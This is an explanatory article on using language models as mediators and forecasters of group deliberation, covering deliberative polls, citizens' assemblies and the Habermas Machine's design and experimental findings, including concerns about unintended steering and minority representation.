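# Language models as mediators and forecasters of group deliberation

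## Group deliberation and the two jobs given to language models

Group deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons on a shared question before they state or restate their views. Juries and committees deliberate, as do the panels of ordinary citizens that governments sometimes convene on questions such as electoral reform. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give two jobs in deliberation to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A mediator model uses each member's views to draft a group statement, a text that all of them might accept. A forecaster model simulates how people would argue and estimates what they would conclude.

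In either job, the model's output amounts to a claim about what a group will agree on, and that claim may help produce the agreement as well as predict it. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but the people a draft compromise describes read it, and they may settle on it when they would otherwise have settled on something else or stayed divided. A city council could cheaply learn something about its citizens by consulting a model that only anticipates their conclusion. But if the model helps produce that conclusion, the people who built it influence the decision, perhaps without wanting to. This effect is called steering, which means any change in a group's decision that a mediator or facilitator causes, whether or not anyone intended it. A facilitator is a person or model that guides a live discussion.

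### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected at random to resemble the population, who work on a public question for months and then vote on recommendations. British Columbia held the first one in 2004, on its electoral system. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD report, Česnulaitytė counted six assemblies that fitted her definition. These assemblies averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over about eleven months.

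The members first learn about the question from experts, interest groups and people it affects, and they can usually ask for more witnesses. Then they weigh the options with the help of trained facilitators and write recommendations together. The whole assembly votes on the final recommendations, most often by majority, and sends its report to the government, often with a minority report attached. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018, which had 100 citizen members, considered abortion and four other subjects. Its recommendations led the government to call a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause.

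A deliberative poll is much shorter, 1.6 days on average in Česnulaitytė's data, and larger, with 226 people on average. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988. The steps run as follows:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the relevant public, stratified so that its make-up matches the population's.
2. The people in the sample answer a first survey before they have seen or discussed any of the project's material.
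3. They receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with one another has checked it for balance and accuracy.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers have assigned them at random, each with a moderator trained to give no hint of his or her own opinion. Each group also agrees on questions to put to experts.
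5. In plenary sessions, panels of experts or politicians with competing views answer those questions.
6. Everyone fills in the first questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where they can, the organisers also survey a control group twice over the same period and give it neither the briefing nor the discussion.

A deliberative poll has no vote and no joint text. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that it does not seek consensus, so that the organisers can study each person's opinion without pressure to conform. If a consensus has formed, it will show up in the questionnaires. In an assembly, somebody has to write the text that the members vote on, and a model could do this as a mediator. A poll produces numbers from before and after the deliberation, which a model could try to predict as a forecaster and an outsider can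 check.

A Deliberative Poll is already a kind of forecast. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run the procedure over 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, says in *What is Deliberative Polling®?* that the changes in opinion represent "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and more engagement. Nobody can check this claim directly, because the public at large never holds the discussion. Its support comes from how well the sample resembles the public and how fairly the organisers run the event. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) find that support good enough to use the results of past polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's opinions.

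### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from around the United States, of whom 523 completed the weekend and the final survey. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaire at about the same times. Participants considered 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Each participant stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout, and sessions lasted 90 minutes.

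Participants' opinions on some proposals changed a lot, while the control group's opinions barely changed on anything. One proposal would have forced undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States. Fishkin and colleagues report that Republican support for it fell from 79% to 40%, and *America in One Room*, by Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, reports a fall from 45% to 25% in the whole sample. Another proposal, known as baby bonds, would have had the government fund a bond for every newborn, to spend on education or other essentials from the age of 18. Democratic support for it fell from 62% to 21%, and support in the whole sample fell from 43% to 13%.

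Existing theories would have given a forecaster conflicting predictions about this result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" holds that discussion tends to push people further the way they already lean, because they hear mostly arguments from their own side and compare themselves with like-minded peers. Fishkin and colleagues expected the reverse from a design with balanced briefings, mixed groups and confidential answers. The parties started out sharply opposed on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 22 of those. That favours Fishkin's expectation, at least under these conditions, though the authors say the results surprised them too.

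Simple rules of thumb predict opinion changes on particular proposals poorly. The rule that deliberation moves people to the left fits the results on immigration but not those on baby bonds. The rule that everyone moves towards the middle also fails on baby bonds, where Republican support started at only 15% and fell to 5%. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap between the parties widened a little, from 4.59 to 4.98 points on the ten-point scale, although a change that small could be due to chance. To do better than these rules, a forecaster has to work out which arguments will persuade which people on each proposal.

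A model that forecasts deliberation probably has to capture the effect of conversation too. The Dallas comparison cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, because the control group had neither. But Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which researchers tested the two separately, and people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Simulating only a person reading a booklet would then miss most of the change in opinion.

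The event used no language model, so it also shows that the question of steering exists before a model takes over any of the work. Organisers chose the proposals, wrote the briefing and trained the moderators, and any of these could tilt a result. More than 90% of the participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about heavy-handed moderators, but it is weaker evidence about subtler influence, since people can only report what they noticed.

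Where a group "ended up" also depends on when its members are surveyed. Follow-up surveys found that some of the changes faded but others lasted. For example, participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later.

### The mediator who hears each side alone

Human mediators often use caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party in private and then proposes a text designed to be acceptable to all of them. Suppose two neighbours are quarrelling over a hedge. One tells the mediator that she wants more light in her kitchen, and the other says that he doesn't want passers-by looking into his garden. The mediator proposes cutting the hedge back beside the kitchen window and leaving it tall along the street. The neighbours may have been too angry to tell each other their reasons, but they could tell the mediator in private.

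The same arrangement gives the mediator considerable power. Only the mediator has heard everything, and the neighbours respond to a proposal that someone else picked from several possible ones. They never exchange reasons directly and learn about each other's thinking only through the mediator's wording, which might not count as deliberation under a strict reading of the definition.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) based the Habermas Machine on caucus mediation. The machine is a system of language models that collects written opinions in private and returns a group statement. Language models suit this format because everything in it can be text.

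### Three kinds of prediction

People who say that a model can "predict a group" may mean any of three things.

The model might predict whether a person will endorse a given text. It takes a draft statement and some information about the person, such as a paragraph giving their opinion, and predicts how they would rate the draft or rank several drafts. The prediction is easy to check by showing the person the drafts and asking for their rating or ranking.

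A language model might predict what a person will say, such as an opinion or an objection. Researchers want this from a persona agent, a model prompted to answer and argue as someone with a given profile, and from a digital representative, a model trained to write what one particular person would write in a group process. These predictions are harder to check, because two quite different paragraphs can both be faithful to the same person.

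A language model might also predict what a group will think after deliberating, such as what share of a sample will support a $15 minimum wage after a weekend of discussion. Someone has to hold the discussion to check the prediction.

Doing well at one of these tasks does not guarantee doing well at another. A model may correctly predict that a farmer would sign a statement on water rights but be unable to write the speech he would give about them. A simulation may produce believable remarks for every member but drift away from the real discussion, because each simulated remark responds to earlier simulated ones and small errors can build up. A crude rule such as "the majority at the start will be the majority at the end" may correctly predict the outcome in many groups, but it gives no information about any individual's reasons.

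The two jobs overlap when a mediator has to predict which statements people will endorse. A mediator that writes many drafts needs a way to choose among them, because tired volunteers cannot be expected to read them all. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the Habermas Machine chooses. One model writes the candidate statements, perhaps 32 of them, and a second, acting as a forecaster, estimates how much a person with a given opinion would like each one. For a group of five, the system turns the resulting 160 estimates into predicted rankings, counts these like votes, and shows the group the winning statement.

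A mediator that accurately forecasts what a group will endorse may still be steering the group. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, but all five would sign either of two statements: one that proposes a trial in local elections, or one that keeps the age at 18 and asks schools to teach more about politics. A mediator with perfect knowledge of what they would endorse could offer either statement and be right. Its choice would determine which of two very different pieces of advice the council receives.

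Predicting whether people will endorse a statement if they read it is different from forecasting where the group would end up without the mediator. The same people can be willing to endorse several incompatible statements, but a forecaster has to name one outcome or give odds. Testing the forecast requires groups that deliberate without the mediator, and a sealed forecast, which the forecaster records beforehand and shows to none of the participants. Some groups may have only one statement that everyone could accept. The mediator then has little room to steer them towards a rival agreement, though it may still determine whether they find that statement. How many acceptable statements a typical group has must be measured, and the number may well differ between a dispute over a hedge and a dispute over abortion.

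### Where people disagree

Much of the interest in using models comes from what Fishkin calls a trilemma. In a democracy, everyone should take part, every voice should count equally and people should think carefully about the issues, but it is hard to achieve all three at once. A mass vote gives up the careful thinking. A deliberative poll keeps equality and careful thought but includes only a few hundred people. A model might ease the trade-off by reading thousands of opinions or by writing on behalf of people who cannot spare a weekend to deliberate.

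Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, hold that mediation finds agreement already within a group's reach, and they describe the aim of their 2024 study as capturing a group's "underlying shared perspectives". Other researchers, mentioned in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, explore models that represent individuals' judgments in collective decisions. Those who favour this approach think a model could speak for people who are absent. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine, takes a third view, that AI should support deliberation in ways that strengthen its human and relational side, which leaves the discussion itself to the group. Someone can hold this view and still believe that the models predict very well, if they value the members working the question out with one another.

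## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By 2022, developers routinely improved language models with human feedback. People rated or compared a model's outputs, and further training made outputs like the preferred ones more likely. This method treats everyone's preferences as the same, which is reasonable for summarising a news article but not for deciding whether to raise taxes on the rich. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) paired each person's feedback with that person's own written opinion, so their system could learn what someone with a particular view would accept.

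### The forerunner of 2022

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK through an online platform and put them in groups of four or five. Each member typed an opinion on a political question. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then wrote statements for the group from those opinions.

In one example, the question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One member thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. A third was mostly happy with the limits and liked the reductions around schools. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as the streets near schools, and that people should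 learn more about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This statement included some of the reasons for lower limits but left out the demand to lower them.

For each group the system wrote 16 candidate statements and kept one. To choose it, a second model, the reward model, estimated how strongly each member would agree with each candidate. The system then had to combine several people's scores into a single value per statement, and for this Bakker and colleagues borrowed a family of formulas from welfare economics. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$ in a group of $n$, the value of a statement is

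$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the geometric mean of the scores takes its place.

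In an invented case with three members, one statement has predicted scores of 6, 6 and 3, and another has 5, 5 and 4. The first statement has the higher average (5 against 4.67), but the second wins under Rawls's rule because its lowest score is higher (4 against 3).

With real groups, the choice of formula made little difference. Bakker and colleagues tried choosing statements by their average score, geometric mean and lowest score, and no formula beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. In the only statistically significant difference, statements chosen for their average score pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen to please that member. Bakker and colleagues suspect that a statement with a high average already tends to satisfy dissenters.

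The training could also be part of the reason. The reward model learned only from pairs of statements that the same person had rated, so the data did not establish whether a 5 meant as much for one member as for another. Adding two points to all of one member's scores would fit those comparisons equally well and would not change which statement has the best average, but it could easily change whose score is the lowest.

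Participants preferred the system's statements more than 70% of the time to those of a Chinchilla model given only written instructions and no further training. Its lead over the same trained model without the selection step was smaller but still statistically significant. Of the rounds in which members started on different sides, 40.8% produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Participants also preferred the best of the model's statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, but this comparison was fairly easy to win because nobody had written those opinions with agreement in mind.

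A mediator could score well on all these tests by writing pleasant prose that would suit any group. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling anyone. Those members agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model did use what people wrote, but the small gap suggests that much of a statement's appeal to a member didn't depend on that member's own words. In about half of the rounds, the whole group had been on the same side from the start, which would also keep the gap small.

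### One round, step by step

Tessler and colleagues named the successor after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A round deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and takes about 15 minutes. Groups usually have five members, and the steps run as follows:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. It can be 10 to 200 words long, and the average is 65.
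2. The generative model, which does the writing, receives all the opinions and produces 16 candidate statements.
3. The personalized reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, given that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. In the main experiments the system repeated steps 2 to 4 to obtain several winners.
5. The members rate and rank these winning statements. The same voting rule, this time with the real rankings, selects the group's initial statement.
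6. Each member writes a critique of that statement, again in private.
7. The system generates and selects again, using the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques, and the members rank the revised statements.
8. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised winner, and answer a short survey about whether their views have changed.

The organisers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements.

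With five members and 16 candidates, each simulated election uses 80 predictions. (The 160 mentioned earlier come from a later illustration with 32 candidates.) The members themselves vote in steps 5 and 7, but only on statements that have already won a simulated election. They never see the dozens of drafts that lost, so much of the selection happens before any member reads a statement.

### Training the generative model

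Tessler and colleagues trained both models on real groups' reactions to statements. They wrote 175 questions, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 from these, and kept about 5,500 after vetting. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 of these questions in 2023. Each round of groups deliberated with the current version of the system, and the researchers used their responses to train the next version.

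The generative model is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with supervised fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the desired output. Each example pairs a question and a group's opinions with a statement that members rated highly for quality. The models wrote these statements in earlier cycles, so human mediators did not have to write any examples.

The developers chose examples by their quality ratings and ignored how much members agreed with the statements. Participants in the 2022 study were told to rate a statement as high in quality if it was clear and coherent and justified its position, whether or not they shared that position. Bakker and colleagues ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would take a range of positions and the selection step could choose among them. They also shuffled the opinions for every draft, which made a member less likely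 to gain influence by coming first in the prompt.

### Training the reward model

The reward model is a much smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters. Bakker and colleagues had already tested their whole system at that size. The small version beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about three times out of four, and lost to the full-sized trained system only 59.4% of the time. But it had learned from data that the large model helped to produce, so the result doesn't show that a small model would have been enough from the start.

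The reward model takes the question, one member's opinion (with the critique, if there is one) and one candidate statement. It outputs a single number, the reward $r$, which represents how much that member would agree with the statement. The model is the same for everyone and is "personalized" only through what each member wrote. Two members who wrote the same text would get identical predicted rankings, even if their backgrounds differed.

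To train it, Tessler and colleagues broke each member's real ranking into pairs. A member who ranked A over B over C supplies three: A over B, A over C, and B over C. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. It sets the probability that a member prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The probability rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher and about 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusted the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The model also learned to predict whether members had rated a statement's quality high or low.

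Tessler and colleagues do not report in their main article how often the reward model's predicted rankings match the real ones, although this number is crucial. Bakker and colleagues tested the earlier reward model by checking how often it picked, from a pair of statements, the one a member had rated higher. They plotted the result but did not give the number in the text. The model beat six simple rules, including one that always picks the longer statement and several that pick whichever statement shares more wording with the member's opinion. A second cycle of data collection improved its accuracy by only about 1%.

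This shows that the model learned to do more than favour long drafts or drafts that repeat a member's own words, but not how often the simulated election discards a draft that the members would have preferred to the winner. Choosing the top prediction out of 16 tends to favour drafts that the model has overrated.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model released in 2024, could predict people's rankings better than the small reward model without any special training. They gave Gemini a member's opinion and asked it to rank the candidate statements. They also ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording. Both methods did better than chance but worse than the reward model. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on people's actual preferences.

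The test measured how well the models predicted rankings, so it is little evidence of whether Gemini would have written better statements, and a current model might close the gap. But it is some evidence that general knowledge of how people talk about politics isn't enough to predict what a particular person will endorse. Anyone who builds a forecaster from prompts alone should check whether it can predict individual views.

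### The simulated election

The 2022 system averaged scores, but the Habermas Machine counts rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain that averaging relies on the doubtful assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since a member who writes that votes at 16 would ruin the country might pull the average further than an equally opposed member who writes calmly. Rankings prevent this because each member has only one first choice, one second choice and so on.

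The machine combines the members' rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidate statements two at a time. In each pair, the statement that more members rank higher beats the other. If one statement beats all the others, the machine chooses it.

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, because the results form a circle. Suppose that in a group of nine, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method scores a chain of victories by the winner's votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from A to C through B scores 6, while C's direct victory over A scores only 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and wins. With three candidates, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest result in the circle.

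Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule with a property called independence of clones. Clones are candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to one another. Under a rule with this property, adding clones of one candidate cannot change whether a different candidate wins. This matters when a language model supplies the candidates, because 16 drafts written from the same five opinions will often include several versions of the same idea. The developers ruled out only exact duplicates.

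An invented example shows what could go wrong otherwise. Five members are choosing between statements A, B and C. Two rank A over B over C, and the other three rank B over C over A. B wins on first choices by 3 to 2 and also beats both A and C in pairwise contests. Now suppose the model adds B2 and B3, which are slight rewordings of B, and each of B's three supporters prefers a different one of the three versions.

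| Member | Ranking of three statements | Ranking after B2 and B3 join |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A, B, B2, B3, C |
| Ben | A, B, C | A, B, B2, B3, C |
| Carla | B, C, A | B, B2, B3, C, A |
| Dev | B, C, A | B2, B3, B, C, A |
| Ewa | B, C, A | B3, B, B2, C, A |

If only first choices counted, A would now win with two votes against one for each version of B, even though nobody has changed their mind and three of the five members put A last. In pairwise contests, every version of B still beats A by 3 to 2. B also beats B2 by 4 to 1, B3 by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0, so the Schulze method selects B, as it did before the copies were added.

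The protection covers only true clones. Two drafts may differ by a single clause, such as "after a trial period", but members who care about that clause may well rank another statement between the two drafts, so they would not be true clones. Also, no voting rule can select a compromise that the generative model never wrote.

Equal votes also don't make the election fair if the reward model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Tessler and colleagues compare the model's ranking to voting, and a voter with a confusing ballot may end up supporting the wrong candidate. The model might wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to put their views in writing, or who write in a non-standard form of English, and their votes would then go to statements they don't want.

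The authors think organisers could openly adjust the separate voting step, for example to give minorities more weight. This is possible in principle, and an open rule is easier to debate than whatever happens inside a language model. But the 2022 result is a reason for caution about how much changing the rule would affect the outcome. If all the drafts are similar, or if one draft is everybody's predicted favourite, different rules will pick much the same statement.

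### What the system does not do

The Habermas Machine works only with what the group's members write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate their exchanges. If the members' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the group statement may be too. For example, if all five members believe that a tax raises ten times its actual revenue, the reward model will correctly predict that they would like a statement based on that belief.

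The Habermas Machine has no equivalent of the briefing booklet in a deliberative poll or the expert witnesses in a citizens' assembly. Even when the researchers ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly, they left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Their main safeguard was to screen the questions beforehand for ones likely to provoke offensive or unproductive answers. They recommend that anyone using the machine for real decisions make it one part of a larger process that selects participants carefully.

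### Changes to the design since 2024

Most of the changes the developers have suggested since 2024 are still proposals. Tessler and colleagues point out that one could build the machine without special training by prompting ordinary chatbots to do each part of the job. Other people could then assemble a version from models they already have. The Gemini comparison suggests that such a version would be weakest at predicting rankings.

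Another proposal is to show members the rankings the reward model predicted for them and let them correct mistakes. When the model is very unsure about someone, the system could ask that person a clarifying question. It could also run the election using a range of rankings the person might plausibly give, instead of a single best guess. Of all the proposed changes, letting members correct their predicted votes would probably do the most to reduce accidental steering, since they currently cannot see the votes the system casts for them. However, making corrections would take time, and the vote was simulated largely to save time.

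Tessler and colleagues suggest that a model could make up for the missing experts by answering members' questions before the group convenes, using either balanced material that organisers have vetted or a web search. It could also help members put their views into words, so that fluent writers would have less of an advantage. Both ideas would let the model influence members' opinions before mediation starts.

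The most ambitious proposals involve much larger groups. Bakker and colleagues kept their groups small partly because the prompt could hold only a handful of opinions. The amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could already fit a thousand opinions. But a statement meant to represent a thousand people is hard to check. It might include opinions that no one expressed, or it might win wide approval because it has almost no content.

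To remedy this, they suggest working upwards in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within ten clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where something had gone missing. But a view held by one resident in ten, if spread evenly, would have only one supporter at each table. It could drop out of all 100 statements at the first stage, even though a hundred people hold it.

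Civic Tech Field Guide's *Habermolt* describes a public experiment that runs the Habermas Machine on a platform for AI agents, with Michiel Bakker among its supervisors. The researchers want to find out how well such agents can learn people's preferences and reach consensus online. In the original design, a person writes the opinion and the reward model predicts only how that person would rank the drafts. If an agent writes the opinion instead, the group statement also depends on the agent's prediction of what the person would have written.

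## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

Nearly all the evidence on how the Habermas Machine works with real groups comes from the team that built it. Tessler and colleagues tested it on adults in the UK in 2023, after registering their sample sizes and main analyses. They examined whether people preferred its statements to a human mediator's, whether critiques improved the statements, and whether members' opinions moved closer together.

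The study had 5,734 participants in all, but no single experiment came close to that size.

| Experiment | People | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 | Do members prefer the machine's statements to a person's? |
| Main cohorts 1 to 3 | 1,692 | Do members prefer the revised statements, and do their opinions converge? |
| Withheld critiques | 245 | Do the critiques themselves improve the statements? |
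| Opinion exposure | 372 | Do opinions converge if members only read one another's views? |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Do the results hold for a representative sample? |

These experiments add up to 2,948 people. The larger total apparently also counts the 2,473 people whose responses trained the models.

Only the 200 people in the virtual citizens' assembly were a representative sample of the UK population. Almost everyone else came from an online platform where people sign up for paid tasks. Some later writers have merged the two groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes the experiments as involving "a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents". Readers could make a similar mistake from the study's abstract, which gives the 5,734 figure in the sentence about people preferring the machine to human mediators. Only 439 people took part in that comparison,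 including the 75 mediators.

### The machine against human mediators

For this experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group liked their statements best. The groups held no discussion. In each of four rounds, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

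Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants estimated a 57.5% chance that the machine's statement would be preferred, with a margin of error from 53.5% to 61.4%. Members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that "More than 56% of participants" preferred the machine, but the 56% is a share of rankings, and the same person could prefer the machine's statement in one round and the mediator's in the next.

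The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, even though the researchers had spent several pilot tests trying to get the mediators to write more. Length affected how people ranked and rated the statements, so it could explain part of the machine's lead. But members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who belonged to none of the groups, also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view than the human ones. They also thought the human statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the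 machine's advantages in the one-page summary printed with their article.

The human mediators weren't professionals, though *habermas machine*, a detailed explainer on the forum LessWrong, goes a little too far in calling them untrained. They also had to work under the machine's conditions, with one attempt at a text and no critiques to learn from. A professional would normally ask the parties questions and try out a proposal before settling on it. The experiment shows that the machine writes a slightly more popular first draft than a motivated amateur. It also does so in seconds, while the amateurs took several minutes, and Tessler and colleagues consider the speed more important than any "superhuman" skill.

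### Whether critiques improve the statement

The three main cohorts went through the whole procedure, including the critiques. Their 349 groups each discussed three questions, for a total of 1,047 rounds. At the end, members chose the revised statement over the initial one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third.

People may like a revised statement simply because they have put more work into it or because they saw it last. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups, who wrote critiques and then compared statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements based on the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for length. So the machine can use the content of critiques to improve its statements.

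The researchers also tested which parts of the machine matter by showing members of the main cohorts statements from versions with a part missing. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

One of these sessions, which *habermas machine* reproduces from the study's supplement, dealt with compulsory voting. The full machine wrote the statement that won the first vote. It acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it, and it proposed that the government raise turnout without coercion, which none of the members had suggested, according to the explainer. The revised statements changed only small details, and the winning one came from a version of the machine without the simulated election. Four of the five members ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

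A good human mediator also suggests things the parties haven't thought of. But a proposal that comes from the mediator can hardly be one the members already shared, even if they all like it once they read it. In this session the machine did more than find the overlap between five paragraphs. It is hard to tell from a single example how often it does this, and the researchers may have picked this one because it was interesting.

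### Whether opinions converge

Before and after each session, members rated their position on every question from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to calculate group agreement, the gap in percentage points between the two sides. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20.

Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. In a group of five, one person who switches from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points. If one person switched in one of every five discussions and nobody else moved, the average rise would be eight points.

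The share of unanimous groups rose more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar changes in the others. A group counted as unanimous if all its members were on the same side, even if some agreed strongly and others only somewhat. A group could therefore become unanimous because a single undecided member picked a side.

Members reported no change in their views in 60.3% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in about two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. For many members, then, the statement may have put into words something they already thought. This is the study's best evidence that the machine finds existing agreement. It isn't conclusive, because an opinion typed in five minutes is rough, and people may prefer a polished text that is close enough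 to what they meant.

Members who liked the final statement more also moved further towards the positions that others in their group had held at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement lets people shift. Another possible explanation is that people who were already inclined to compromise rated the statement more highly.

### The opinion-exposure control

A group statement tells each member something about what the others think, so Tessler and colleagues tested whether that information alone would bring people together without a mediator. In this test, 372 people in 75 groups wrote their opinions as usual but then read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement fell by half a point, well within what chance would produce, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

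Members did not find any of this agreement by reading one another's words, as they should have if it had been obvious there. The mediated text therefore contributed something to the agreement measured in the second survey.

But the control doesn't show that mediation works better than conversation, because its members only read each other's opinions. They couldn't reply, ask what someone meant or trade concessions. They also skipped the critique phase, so they spent less effort on each question than the mediated groups did. The article's summary nevertheless describes them as having "directly exchanged views", and Sharoff goes further and contrasts the machine with "unmediated discussions".

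This matters because discussion seems to produce most of the effect of a deliberative poll. A fair test would give some groups the machine and others an hour of free discussion, with the same questions and surveys. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the machine is better than ordinary discussion at bringing people together, or much worse. Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine confines each participant to an individual, private space. The control groups were confined in the same way.

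The comparison with human mediators also suggests that the model only partly explains the convergence in opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. They had not planned this analysis, and the human may have won in rounds where the group was easy to write for. But *habermas machine*, drawing on the supplement, reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did overall. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the convergence may come from caucus mediation, whether a human or a machine does the mediating. If they are right, human mediators already had this kind of influence, and a language model makes it cheap and fast.

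The surveys can't show what sort of agreement the groups reached. Members filled in the second survey as soon as the session ended, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted a week. Even after America in One Room, some changes of opinion faded. According to Communications of the ACM, Tessler and colleagues also didn't measure whether members' attitudes to one another changed. Two people may sign the same paragraph about immigration without feeling any less contempt for the other side.

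### What happened to minority views

A mediator could raise group agreement just by stating the majority's view and leaving the minority to give in. About 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement, so Tessler and colleagues could check how much weight the statements gave to each side.

They did this with a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no, and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and every statement then had a position on that line. If the minority's opinions sit at position $m$, the majority's at $M$ and the group statement at $s$, the minority's weight $w$ is, in simplified form, the number that satisfies

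$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

If the minority is at 0, the majority at 1 and the statement at 0.7, the minority's weight is 0.3. In a group of five with two dissenters, that would be a little less than their 0.4 share of the members.

Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their weight in the initial statements was also 0.29. It rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because dissenters had more to criticize in the first statement and the machine took their criticisms into account. Since members also preferred the revised statements, the extra weight doesn't seem to have hurt the majority much.

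These weights are approximate, even though they are given to two decimal places. Members' positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they gave in the survey, so the line accounts for about 41% of the variation in survey positions. It also measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could have the right lean but omit the reason that mattered most to a dissenter.

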